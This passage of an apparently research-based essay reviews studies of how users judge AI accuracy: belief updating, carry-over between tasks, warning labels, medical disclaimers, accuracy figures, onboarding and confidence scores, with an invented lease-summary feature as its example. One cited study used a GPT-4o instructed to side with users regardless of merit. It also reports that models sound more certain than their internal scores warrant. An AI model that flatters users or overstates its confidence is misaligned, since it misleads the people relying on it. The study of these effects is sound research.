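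A third of the workers never saw any true scores. They expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and a human partner by 0.8. The rest saw the true scores after every set, but even after 16 sets they rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 questions higher than an equally strong person.

Workers also expected the AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true patterns were similar for both. Workers with a weak AI partner initially underestimated it on math and video games. When the first results came in, they lowered their estimates on all four topics by similar amounts, including the two that were already too low.

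In Lee and See's terms, the workers' trust in the AI had poor functional specificity. They came to rate the AI higher on some topics than on others, but their estimates stayed close to its overall average. The experiment took place when chatbots were new to most people, and years of use may have taught some users where AI is weak. However, the workers had received 16 rounds of exact scores, which is far better feedback than chatbot users normally get.

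### Learning from right and wrong answers

Suppose the tenant thinks the contract button is right 80% of the time, then checks ten of its answers and finds only four correct. How far should the estimate fall? That depends on how firmly the tenant held it. One standard method treats the initial belief as if it came from a number of imaginary past cases. Let b be the initial belief, w the number of past cases it is worth, n the number of new answers and k the number of those that were right. Then:

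- new belief = (w × b + k) / (w + n)

If the initial belief counts as much as ten past cases, the new belief is (10 × 0.8 + 4) / (10 + 10), or 60%. This is the Bayesian answer, the one that follows from probability theory given that starting point.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared real people with this standard in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants did three tasks with what they understood to be a single AI assistant: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds across the study. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer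 and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

To get a value of w for each person, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to drop to about 73% after one wrong answer is treating the starting belief as worth ten past cases, eight of them right, since one more wrong answer makes it 8 out of 11, or 72.7%.

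Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the formula required. The main estimate was 52%, and other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave 47% to 49%. At half the required change, the tenant's belief would fall from 80% to only 70%. The formula used each participant's own forecasts, so participants learned more slowly than those forecasts implied they would.

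The error matters because participants were more likely to leave an answer to the AI when they thought the AI was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability. Slow learning can also lead users to rely on a feature too little. If a maker fixes a bad feature, users who remember the old version may keep rejecting its answers for some time.

People probably learn even more slowly outside the laboratory. Participants saw the correct answer within moments, whereas a tenant may discover an omitted clause a year later or never. The tenant is also more likely to discover some errors than others. They will notice a wrong rent figure when the first bill arrives, but may not learn of a missing indemnity clause until someone is hurt.

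People's initial beliefs about the system's accuracy also varied. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial belief 8.4 points higher. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic in this study, whereas in the Italian study, people with greater awareness of AI trusted it slightly less. The results may differ because this study asked about expected accuracy and the Italian one about trust, but neither supports assuming that knowledgeable users will be wary.

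### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

The same participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate than another participant did typically began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. So if the tenant believes the assistant's summaries are 70% accurate when the estimate should be 60%, the tenant will also expect 3 or 4 points more accuracy when the assistant drafts a letter to the landlord.

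At least some of the carry-over between tasks is real, rather than a result of some people being optimistic about everything. Biswas and colleagues adjusted for stable differences between participants and randomized the order of the tasks. When they left participants' stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people expected on the next. General optimism would not explain this, because it would not depend on which task came first. When the researchers included the stated beliefs, actual accuracy made no further difference, so it had affected expectations only through the impression it left.

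Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. Participants believed that a single assistant was doing all three tasks, and good performance on one task is normally some evidence of good performance on another. They could not have known that the researchers had set the three accuracy levels separately. With a real product, the right amount of carry-over depends on how closely its abilities are correlated.

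### Why success on hard tasks is misleading

A person who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones of the same kind. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly add. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence that a person is capable, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence that they aren't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for people's application of this reasoning to AI.

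The researchers measured the difficulty of 414 school math problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict its performance. These people expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, though their predictions fell about half as steeply as those another group made about a person. Participants also raised their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

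In a second experiment, human projection affected which tasks people gave to the AI. Participants chose between an AI and a human for 60 math problems of two kinds, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose between the AI and the human for ten more problems of each kind.

| Type of problem | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
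| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name, a typing effect and human-like wording, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up choosing the AI for everything. When the same AI was presented as a "black box" with no human touches, 73% found the best policy and 15% ended up choosing the AI for everything.

The mistake had only a small effect on scores. Over the final 20 problems, the best policy would yield 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on every problem. Participants had little chance to notice so small a difference, especially since they never saw how the option they hadn't picked would have done. The study was also small, with fewer than 60 people in each of the two groups. Still, the result gives makers of narrow features a reason to avoid human names and manners, which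 seem to encourage users to expect a feature to be good at the same things people are.

Human projection can also put people off a good product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of useless answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually helpful. Half saw errors a person might make, comparable to explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger errors, comparable to answering the same question with a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

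The strange errors reduced confidence in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 parents in the first group and 15 in the second then used the chatbot, so the effect on actual use is uncertain. Users evidently judge specialized products this way too. A tenant may abandon the contract button if it once summarizes a lease as though it were a recipe, however good its other summaries are.

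### When a better model does worse

Users of a general assistant decide which questions to ask it, so a wrong belief about its abilities can lower its accuracy in practice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. If users see A's limits and ask it only for arithmetic, it will be right every time. If B's success with multivariable calculus leads them to ask it for all three equally often, it will be right only two thirds of the time, even though it can answer everything A can and more.

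To learn how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers were more likely to change it than right ones. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about color barely raised people's confidence that the model could answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered it.

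Vafa and colleagues then asked how well these expectations matched the performance of eight models, depending on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α, using a model with a chance b of being right is worthwhile when b − α(1 − b) is at least zero, which means:

- b ≥ α / (1 + α)

A user needs to be 50% confident in an answer to rely on it if a mistake would do as much harm as a right answer would do good, and 99% confident if a mistake would do 99 times as much harm. At the 50% threshold, people's expectations matched the actual performance of GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, better than that of any other model. At the 99% threshold, they matched it worst, because seeing GPT-4 answer correctly had made people too confident about questions it would get wrong.

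The scores at the 99% threshold were close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best-fitting model. They also came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions and from a program trained to imitate the survey answers. All eight models are now obsolete. The result is best read as an early sign that a more capable model isn't automatically easier to judge.

A narrow feature limits how much users can misjudge its abilities, because its maker decides what they can ask it to do. A user who overestimates a button that summarizes contracts can't ask it about calculus, and can only misjudge how well it summarizes.

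### Do today's models still fail at easy things?

Much better models might have made human projection harmless, because it matters little that people expect a model to do easy things if it can do nearly everything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a recent test of this, with 544 questions meant to be easy for people. They include counting objects in a picture, naming colors and following simple rules about letters. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variations.

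The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the top five averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was right 91% of the time on single tries, scored 63%.

Models tended to do worse on the types of question where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between their scores across 19 types. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models were among their least accurate at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest. In the final test, questions that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three had solved.

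The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had gotten wrong. This selection may also explain part of the negative correlation, because kinds of questions that are easy for both people and models would have produced few failures and mostly been excluded. People averaged 91% on the original questions in the final set. The human and model scores come from different, overlapping sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

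Even so, how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to where a current model will make mistakes. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. A tenant who has watched an assistant explain a dense indemnity clause would naturally trust it to count the ticked boxes on a scanned inspection form, though it may be more likely to get the count wrong. If the maker's feature accepts only typed leases, the tenant can't rely on it for the count.

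Limiting a feature's scope can't remove all the unevenness, because a model's performance can vary even across nearly identical questions. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions of a question, it usually failed on just one version and got the other three right on every try. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and seldom missed the others. So even when four leases look much alike, three good summaries from a model are weaker evidence that the fourth will be good than three from a careful person would be.

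### Would separate features keep beliefs separate?

If people carry beliefs from task to task within one assistant, dividing it into separate features might help. The tenant would have one button for summaries and another for drafting letters, and could learn to trust the first and check the second. Lee and See's review offers some support, since operators who saw a fault in one automatic controller did not lose trust in similar but separate ones. Biswas and colleagues also recommend that designers present different tasks separately. But all their participants used one assistant, so the study doesn't show how much carry-over would remain if the tasks were separated.

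Some evidence suggests that distrust of one AI feature might carry over substantially to others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson et al. that found a "one bad apple" effect, in which people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly. In another study they cite, by Manoli et al., people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. If people think of "AI" as one thing with one level of ability, as the trivia experiment suggests, a failure by one feature may reduce their trust in another even when the two have different labels. Landrum's participants made little distinction between a specialist AI and a general one even when told how they differed.

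Software buttons are also harder to tell apart than industrial controllers. Two buttons in a document program may look alike, share a logo and return text in the same style, so users have few reminders that one is more reliable than the other.

Researchers could adapt Biswas's experiment to answer this question. They would keep the three tasks and the scripted answers, tell half of the participants that one assistant handles everything, and give the other half three features with different names and layouts. If separating the features reduces carryover between tasks, a belief 10 points higher after one task should raise the next starting belief by clearly less than 3 or 4 points in the second group. A further comparison using different names but the same layout would show whether different names alone are enough.

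Separating features completely would not always be an improvement. Two features that run on the same model can share a weakness, such as misreading dates in scanned documents. A tenant who catches that error in a summary should also check the dates in the drafted letter, but may not think to if the two buttons seem unrelated.

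## Telling users the limits before they start

A tenant might judge the contract button more accurately if its maker explained its limits first. The maker can do this on an opening screen, in a short tutorial, or in a permanent line under the text box. The explanation can be as vague as "AI can make mistakes" or as specific as a list of the clauses the button tends to miss.

Users who see a general warning learn only that errors happen. An accuracy figure shows how often they happen on average, and examples show what some of them look like. A description of the conditions in which the system fails can help users decide which outputs to check, and guided practice lets them try checking a few.

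### General warnings

OpenAI once warned users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, the line under the text box later became "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The newer wording no longer specifies what kind of information might be wrong.

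*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested a general warning on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a fixed conversation between a user and a chatbot. Some first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Its effect size for perceived trustworthiness (Cohen's f) was 0.07, compared with 0.55 for people's existing attitudes toward chatbots.

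The 55% of participants who failed a question about the disclaimer may not have noticed it, but excluding them did not change the result. The chatbot's information was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether ChatGPT's warning line changes what people do. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, and let the student switch. Students who also saw the warning line switched 15.9% of the time, and the others switched 15.3%.

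This result is less decisive than the title suggests. The students seldom followed the advice anyway, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The margin of error is also so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, switching was not clearly a mistake.

A warning can also lower trust without changing behavior. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Compared with no banner, a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Warnings that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", some of which also described the harm this can do, lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18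 standard deviations. But they did not significantly change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI without reducing its influence. Their data support this, but not conclusively. The stronger warnings could plausibly have reduced people's belief that they were right by up to 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter.

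The most favorable result comes from an experiment that attached the warning to every piece of advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On logic questions, where half of the advice was wrong, this group did better at telling good advice from bad:

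| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder | 71% | 44% |

The reminder did not reliably improve this ability when people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The logic result is also weak, because each person answered only two logic questions and the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them think harder than a typical chatbot user would. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as users get used to the reminder.

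Encouraging distrust can backfire. Peters and Scharlau urged people to be skeptical of an AI's advice about classifying images, and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. The call for skepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research center, TRR 318. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident, but it relies on ratings from 52 mostly young and highly educated people and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

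In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They recommend measuring separately whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. A general warning mainly encourages doubt. A tenant who doubts the summary still doesn't know which clause might be missing and has twelve pages to read to find out.

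### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have largely stopped including general warnings in their medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions to models released from 2022 to early 2025, asking each question three times. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

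| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where errors would do the most harm.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but their results for individual models don't fit the 1.05% figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone added a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Even if the other three models from 2025 had added none, the average across the four would be about 10%.

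Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The experiments on general warnings give little reason to think that restoring a disclaimer with fixed wording would change what patients do. Patients may also still see a warning elsewhere on the screen, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box. The researchers accessed the models through APIs, so their count excludes these warnings.

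### Overall accuracy figures

An average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose the contract button leaves out an important term in 2% of ordinary leases and 20% of leases with an amendment. If one lease in ten has an amendment, the button fails on 3.8% of all leases, and its maker can truthfully advertise it as 96% accurate. A tenant with an amended lease who relied on that figure would be far too confident.

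In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found a case where people who were told an AI's average accuracy did worse with its help than people working alone. Their 225 participants classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite photographs by what they showed, or birds by species. Some worked alone, and others had a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. Of the 30 items each person saw, 20 were ordinary, and the AI was right on 95% of these. It was right on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. In the bird task, the 20% group consisted of two species of woodpecker, which people with the AI identified less accurately than people working alone.

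Once people start using a system, the accuracy they observe also affects how much they trust and rely on it, according to a 2019 study by Yin et al. cited by Cabrera and colleagues. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that observed accuracy often outweighs both stated accuracy and the model's reported confidence. A stated figure may therefore matter most to people who can't observe accuracy for themselves, such as a tenant who summarizes one lease a year.

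### Examples and a disclosed weakness

Ventura and colleagues also ran the most detailed test of what to tell people before they start. They showed 418 UK adults an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person rated 15 of its predictions, each shown with the photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

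Everyone received the same basic introduction, including the AI's overall accuracy. The researchers then varied the examples. The last column gives the average trust in individual predictions, estimated from their statistical model:

| Version | What people saw before starting | Trust (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | No examples | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions | 70 |
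| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| Both | One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
| Weakness disclosed | The same as "both", plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction | 73 |

People who learned about the weakness trusted the predictions about 6 points more than people who saw no examples, and estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher. Both differences remained when the researchers adjusted for people's general trust in AI and their knowledge of AI and skin cancer. A frank disclosure could therefore make users less cautious, even if the maker expects it to make them more cautious.

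However, the disclosure may not have caused the increase, because people in that group also saw two examples, which the low-information group did not. The disclosure group's trust was only about 2 points higher than that of the group that saw both kinds of example without the disclosure, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the examples were positive or negative made no significant difference either.

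Ventura and colleagues focused mainly on calibration, measured as the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. They used six benchmarks for that performance, including the AI's accuracy on the 15 cases the person saw. The weakness group differed significantly from the low-information group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. No group that saw only examples differed from the low-information group as often.

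These differences do not establish that the disclosure improved calibration. The weakness group gave higher ratings, which would on average be closer to a high benchmark and further from a low one. The researchers call the differences between the two groups inconsistent, and the onboarding version explained only about 3% of the variation in calibration.

Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set affected trust ratings slightly more than the onboarding version did. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings, and the onboarding version added 5.4%. For trust calibration and estimated accuracy, the set explained 31% and 33% of the variation and appeared to matter ten times as much as the onboarding version. But part of this comes from how the researchers measured calibration. If everyone rated every prediction 70, and the AI was right 70% of the time in one set and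 50% in another, the gap between rating and accuracy would be 0 in the first set and 20 in the second. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference.

Participants did not improve steadily with experience. Their trust fell by about 0.2 points with each case, or roughly 3 points over the whole task, and this small trend was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the onboarding version. This is unsurprising, because participants never found out which predictions were right. The trivia players and scripted-assistant users described earlier did get such feedback, but still learned slowly or unevenly.

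The disclosure was also hard to act on. Participants knew that a small change to a photograph could alter a prediction, but they couldn't tell which of the 15 predictions were vulnerable to such a change, so they had reason to doubt all of them.

### Descriptions of when the system fails

Users can act on a description of an AI's weakness only if they can recognize the cases it covers. Cabrera and colleagues gave a third group of participants descriptions that met this condition. Whenever an item was one of the two types the AI handled poorly, a line beside it gave the AI's accuracy on that type. The experiment therefore tested the content of a good limit statement, but not whether people remember one they read before starting.

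With the woodpeckers, people who had the descriptions were more accurate than people who had only the AI and its 90% figure. The descriptions removed the harm the AI had done.

In the fake review task, by contrast, the descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy on either kind of review the AI handled badly: those under 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. Every review was either real or fake, so where the AI was 20% accurate, people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its answer. The researchers suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A maker may therefore need to state the recommended action, even if it seems obvious.

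Most of the improvement on reviews came from the ordinary items, where the AI was right 95% of the time. People with only the AI did 13 or 14 points better on these items than people working alone, and people who also had the descriptions did 20 or 21 points better. Knowing where the AI was weak may have made people more willing to rely on it elsewhere. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, whereas the chatbot banners lowered trust but had no clear effect on behavior.

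Blanchard and colleagues overstate this study's results when they summarize it as showing better error-checking and reliance in all three tasks. In the satellite task, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, the descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy. In the other two tasks, people with descriptions scored significantly higher overall than people working alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds, but not significantly higher than people who had the AI without descriptions.

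Other studies favor specific notices. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) report that a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu et al., 2025), participants given answers with many false statements were 56% accurate with no warning, 69% with a standard warning and 81% with a tailored one.

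Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, easy to act on, and limited to common or serious failures. People start to ignore warnings that appear too often, so a lease feature with thirty known weaknesses should probably mention only the two or three that could cost tenants the most.

### Lessons and guided practice

A maker can also teach users about AI in general, but a lesson may make them reject good answers along with bad ones. Puppart and Aru gave 19 Estonian high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. Another 17 students read only a short introduction. Both groups then worked on eight math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong.

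| | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 56% | 19% |
| Full text | 49% | 37% |

For every four wrong and four right suggestions, students who read the full text rejected about 0.3 more of the wrong ones and 0.7 more of the right ones. Only the increase in under-reliance was statistically significant, but with 36 students, the study was too small to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, so short lessons don't always increase under-reliance.

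A lesson may be better than a general warning at teaching people which questions to ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions but not lower-risk ones, a kind of distinction that general warnings fail to produce. But the researchers measured what people intended to ask, not whether they could spot a wrong answer.

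AI errors can still mislead people who have taken longer courses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. All the physicians had completed the program, so the trial doesn't show how much it helped them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

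Guided practice is more specific to one system. Users try typical cases, decide whether to accept the output, and then see whether they were right. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar et al. that chooses the examples by finding groups of similar cases where the model fails. They suggest such examples could cover weaknesses a written description misses.

Their own results suggest that people need practice even with a good description. In the review task, people who had the descriptions began at about the same accuracy as people with only the AI, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, or about 18 points over 30 items. In the bird task, they improved half as fast. A tenant who reads one description and then summarizes one lease would get little of this benefit.

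The maker of the contract button could let new users practice on a few sample leases, including an amended lease with a term missing from its summary, and ask them to find the missing term. It should not choose the leases at random, because with a 3.8% failure rate, 82% of users would see no failure in five random leases and might become more confident than before. The maker should also explain that it chose the faulty example on purpose, or users may think that one summary in five is wrong.

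### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose the contract button currently carries the line "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." Using the invented failure rates from the accuracy example, its maker could replace this with:

> This button summarizes leases. The summary leaves out an important term for about 1 in 5 leases that have an amendment and about 1 in 50 that don't. If your lease has an amendment, read the whole amendment and check the rent, end date and notice period against the summary before you sign.

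The new version includes the task, the condition, the failure rate and what to do. The tenant can recognize the condition without legal knowledge, and the recommended check takes much less time than rereading the whole lease.

At these invented rates, 1,000 leases would produce 38 faulty summaries, 20 of them among the 100 leases with an amendment. If tenants checked only those 100 and found every omission, they would catch 53% of the errors by checking 10% of the leases. Tenants who responded to the vague warning by checking leases at random would have to check 53% of them to catch as many.

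The other 18 errors would be in leases without an amendment, which tenants would have less reason to check. The statement also gives the lower rate because tenants might otherwise assume that summaries of these leases are always complete.

To publish such figures, the maker has to test amended leases separately, since a random sample would include few of them. If the maker tested 100 amended leases and found 20 faulty summaries, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to say "about 1 time in 5". A maker that hasn't run these tests can still name the condition and the action without the numbers.

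None of these experiments tested a notice with all four parts that people read only before starting. The maker could test one by showing each version to half of its new users, then giving everyone the same sample leases, some with amendments and some with faulty summaries. The new statement would need to help users catch more faulty summaries without making them reject more good ones.

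## Showing limits during use

An opening screen can give the contract button's failure rate for amended leases, but it can't show the tenant that a particular figure in a summary, such as a notice period of 60 days, is doubtful. To flag that figure, the maker has to extract a confidence score for it, check how well such scores predict errors, and display the result. The warning can fail at any of these steps, or when the tenant decides whether to open the lease.

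### Estimating confidence in one answer

The maker could read the probability the model gave to "60" when it wrote the summary. This works poorly for longer answers, because the model can word the same fact in many ways, each with its own probability. For short trivia answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the two replies. If "true" gets 0.63 and "false" gets 0.27, with the rest going to other words, the confidence score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27), or 70%.

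The maker can also ask the model how confident it is. This requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research by Xiong et al. that found it less accurate than using them.

### Checking confidence against outcomes

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far a set of scores is from this ideal. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

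- expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the maker checks 100 notice periods against the leases:

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 90% | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60% | 28 | 70% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.10. The scores are too high in one group and too low in the other, but the measure adds the sizes of the gaps, so they don't cancel. A maker who compared only the overall averages, 78% confidence and 76% accuracy, would miss most of the problem.

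The maker could remove the calibration error on these answers by displaying 80% and 70% instead of 90% and 60%. But that wouldn't help the tenant find the mistakes, because 12 of the 24 wrong answers are in the high-confidence group. Displaying 76% beside every answer would also remove the calibration error, but it would give the tenant no reason to check one answer before another.

Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the measure used in the hospital study. Here it compares right answers with wrong ones, and the example scores only 0.57, little better than guessing.

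### What people think the model knows

A well-calibrated model doesn't make its users well calibrated, because they normally see only its prose. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The models' internal scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing.

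People also overestimated the models' accuracy, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. The size of this overestimate is probably not typical, because the researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence and so included unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of trivia. However, the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

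In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest versions. If the contract button adds a paragraph of reasoning to the notice period, the tenant may trust the figure more without being better able to tell whether it is wrong.

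The wording also strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. It was lowest when answers began "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for confidence scores up to 65% and "sure" as a match for scores above 75%.

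| Model | Measure | Model's own score | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

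Matched wording improved every result, but nobody in the study used a system that worked this way. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, so the improvement looks larger than it would be with new users. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error averaged 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations.

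Matched wording improved people's judgments about the AI, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When people rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. The tenant can check a doubtful answer against the lease, which is in the same program, so a warning beside the notice period should link to the clause that the period came from.

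Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its internal scores warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports that answer.

### Hedging in words

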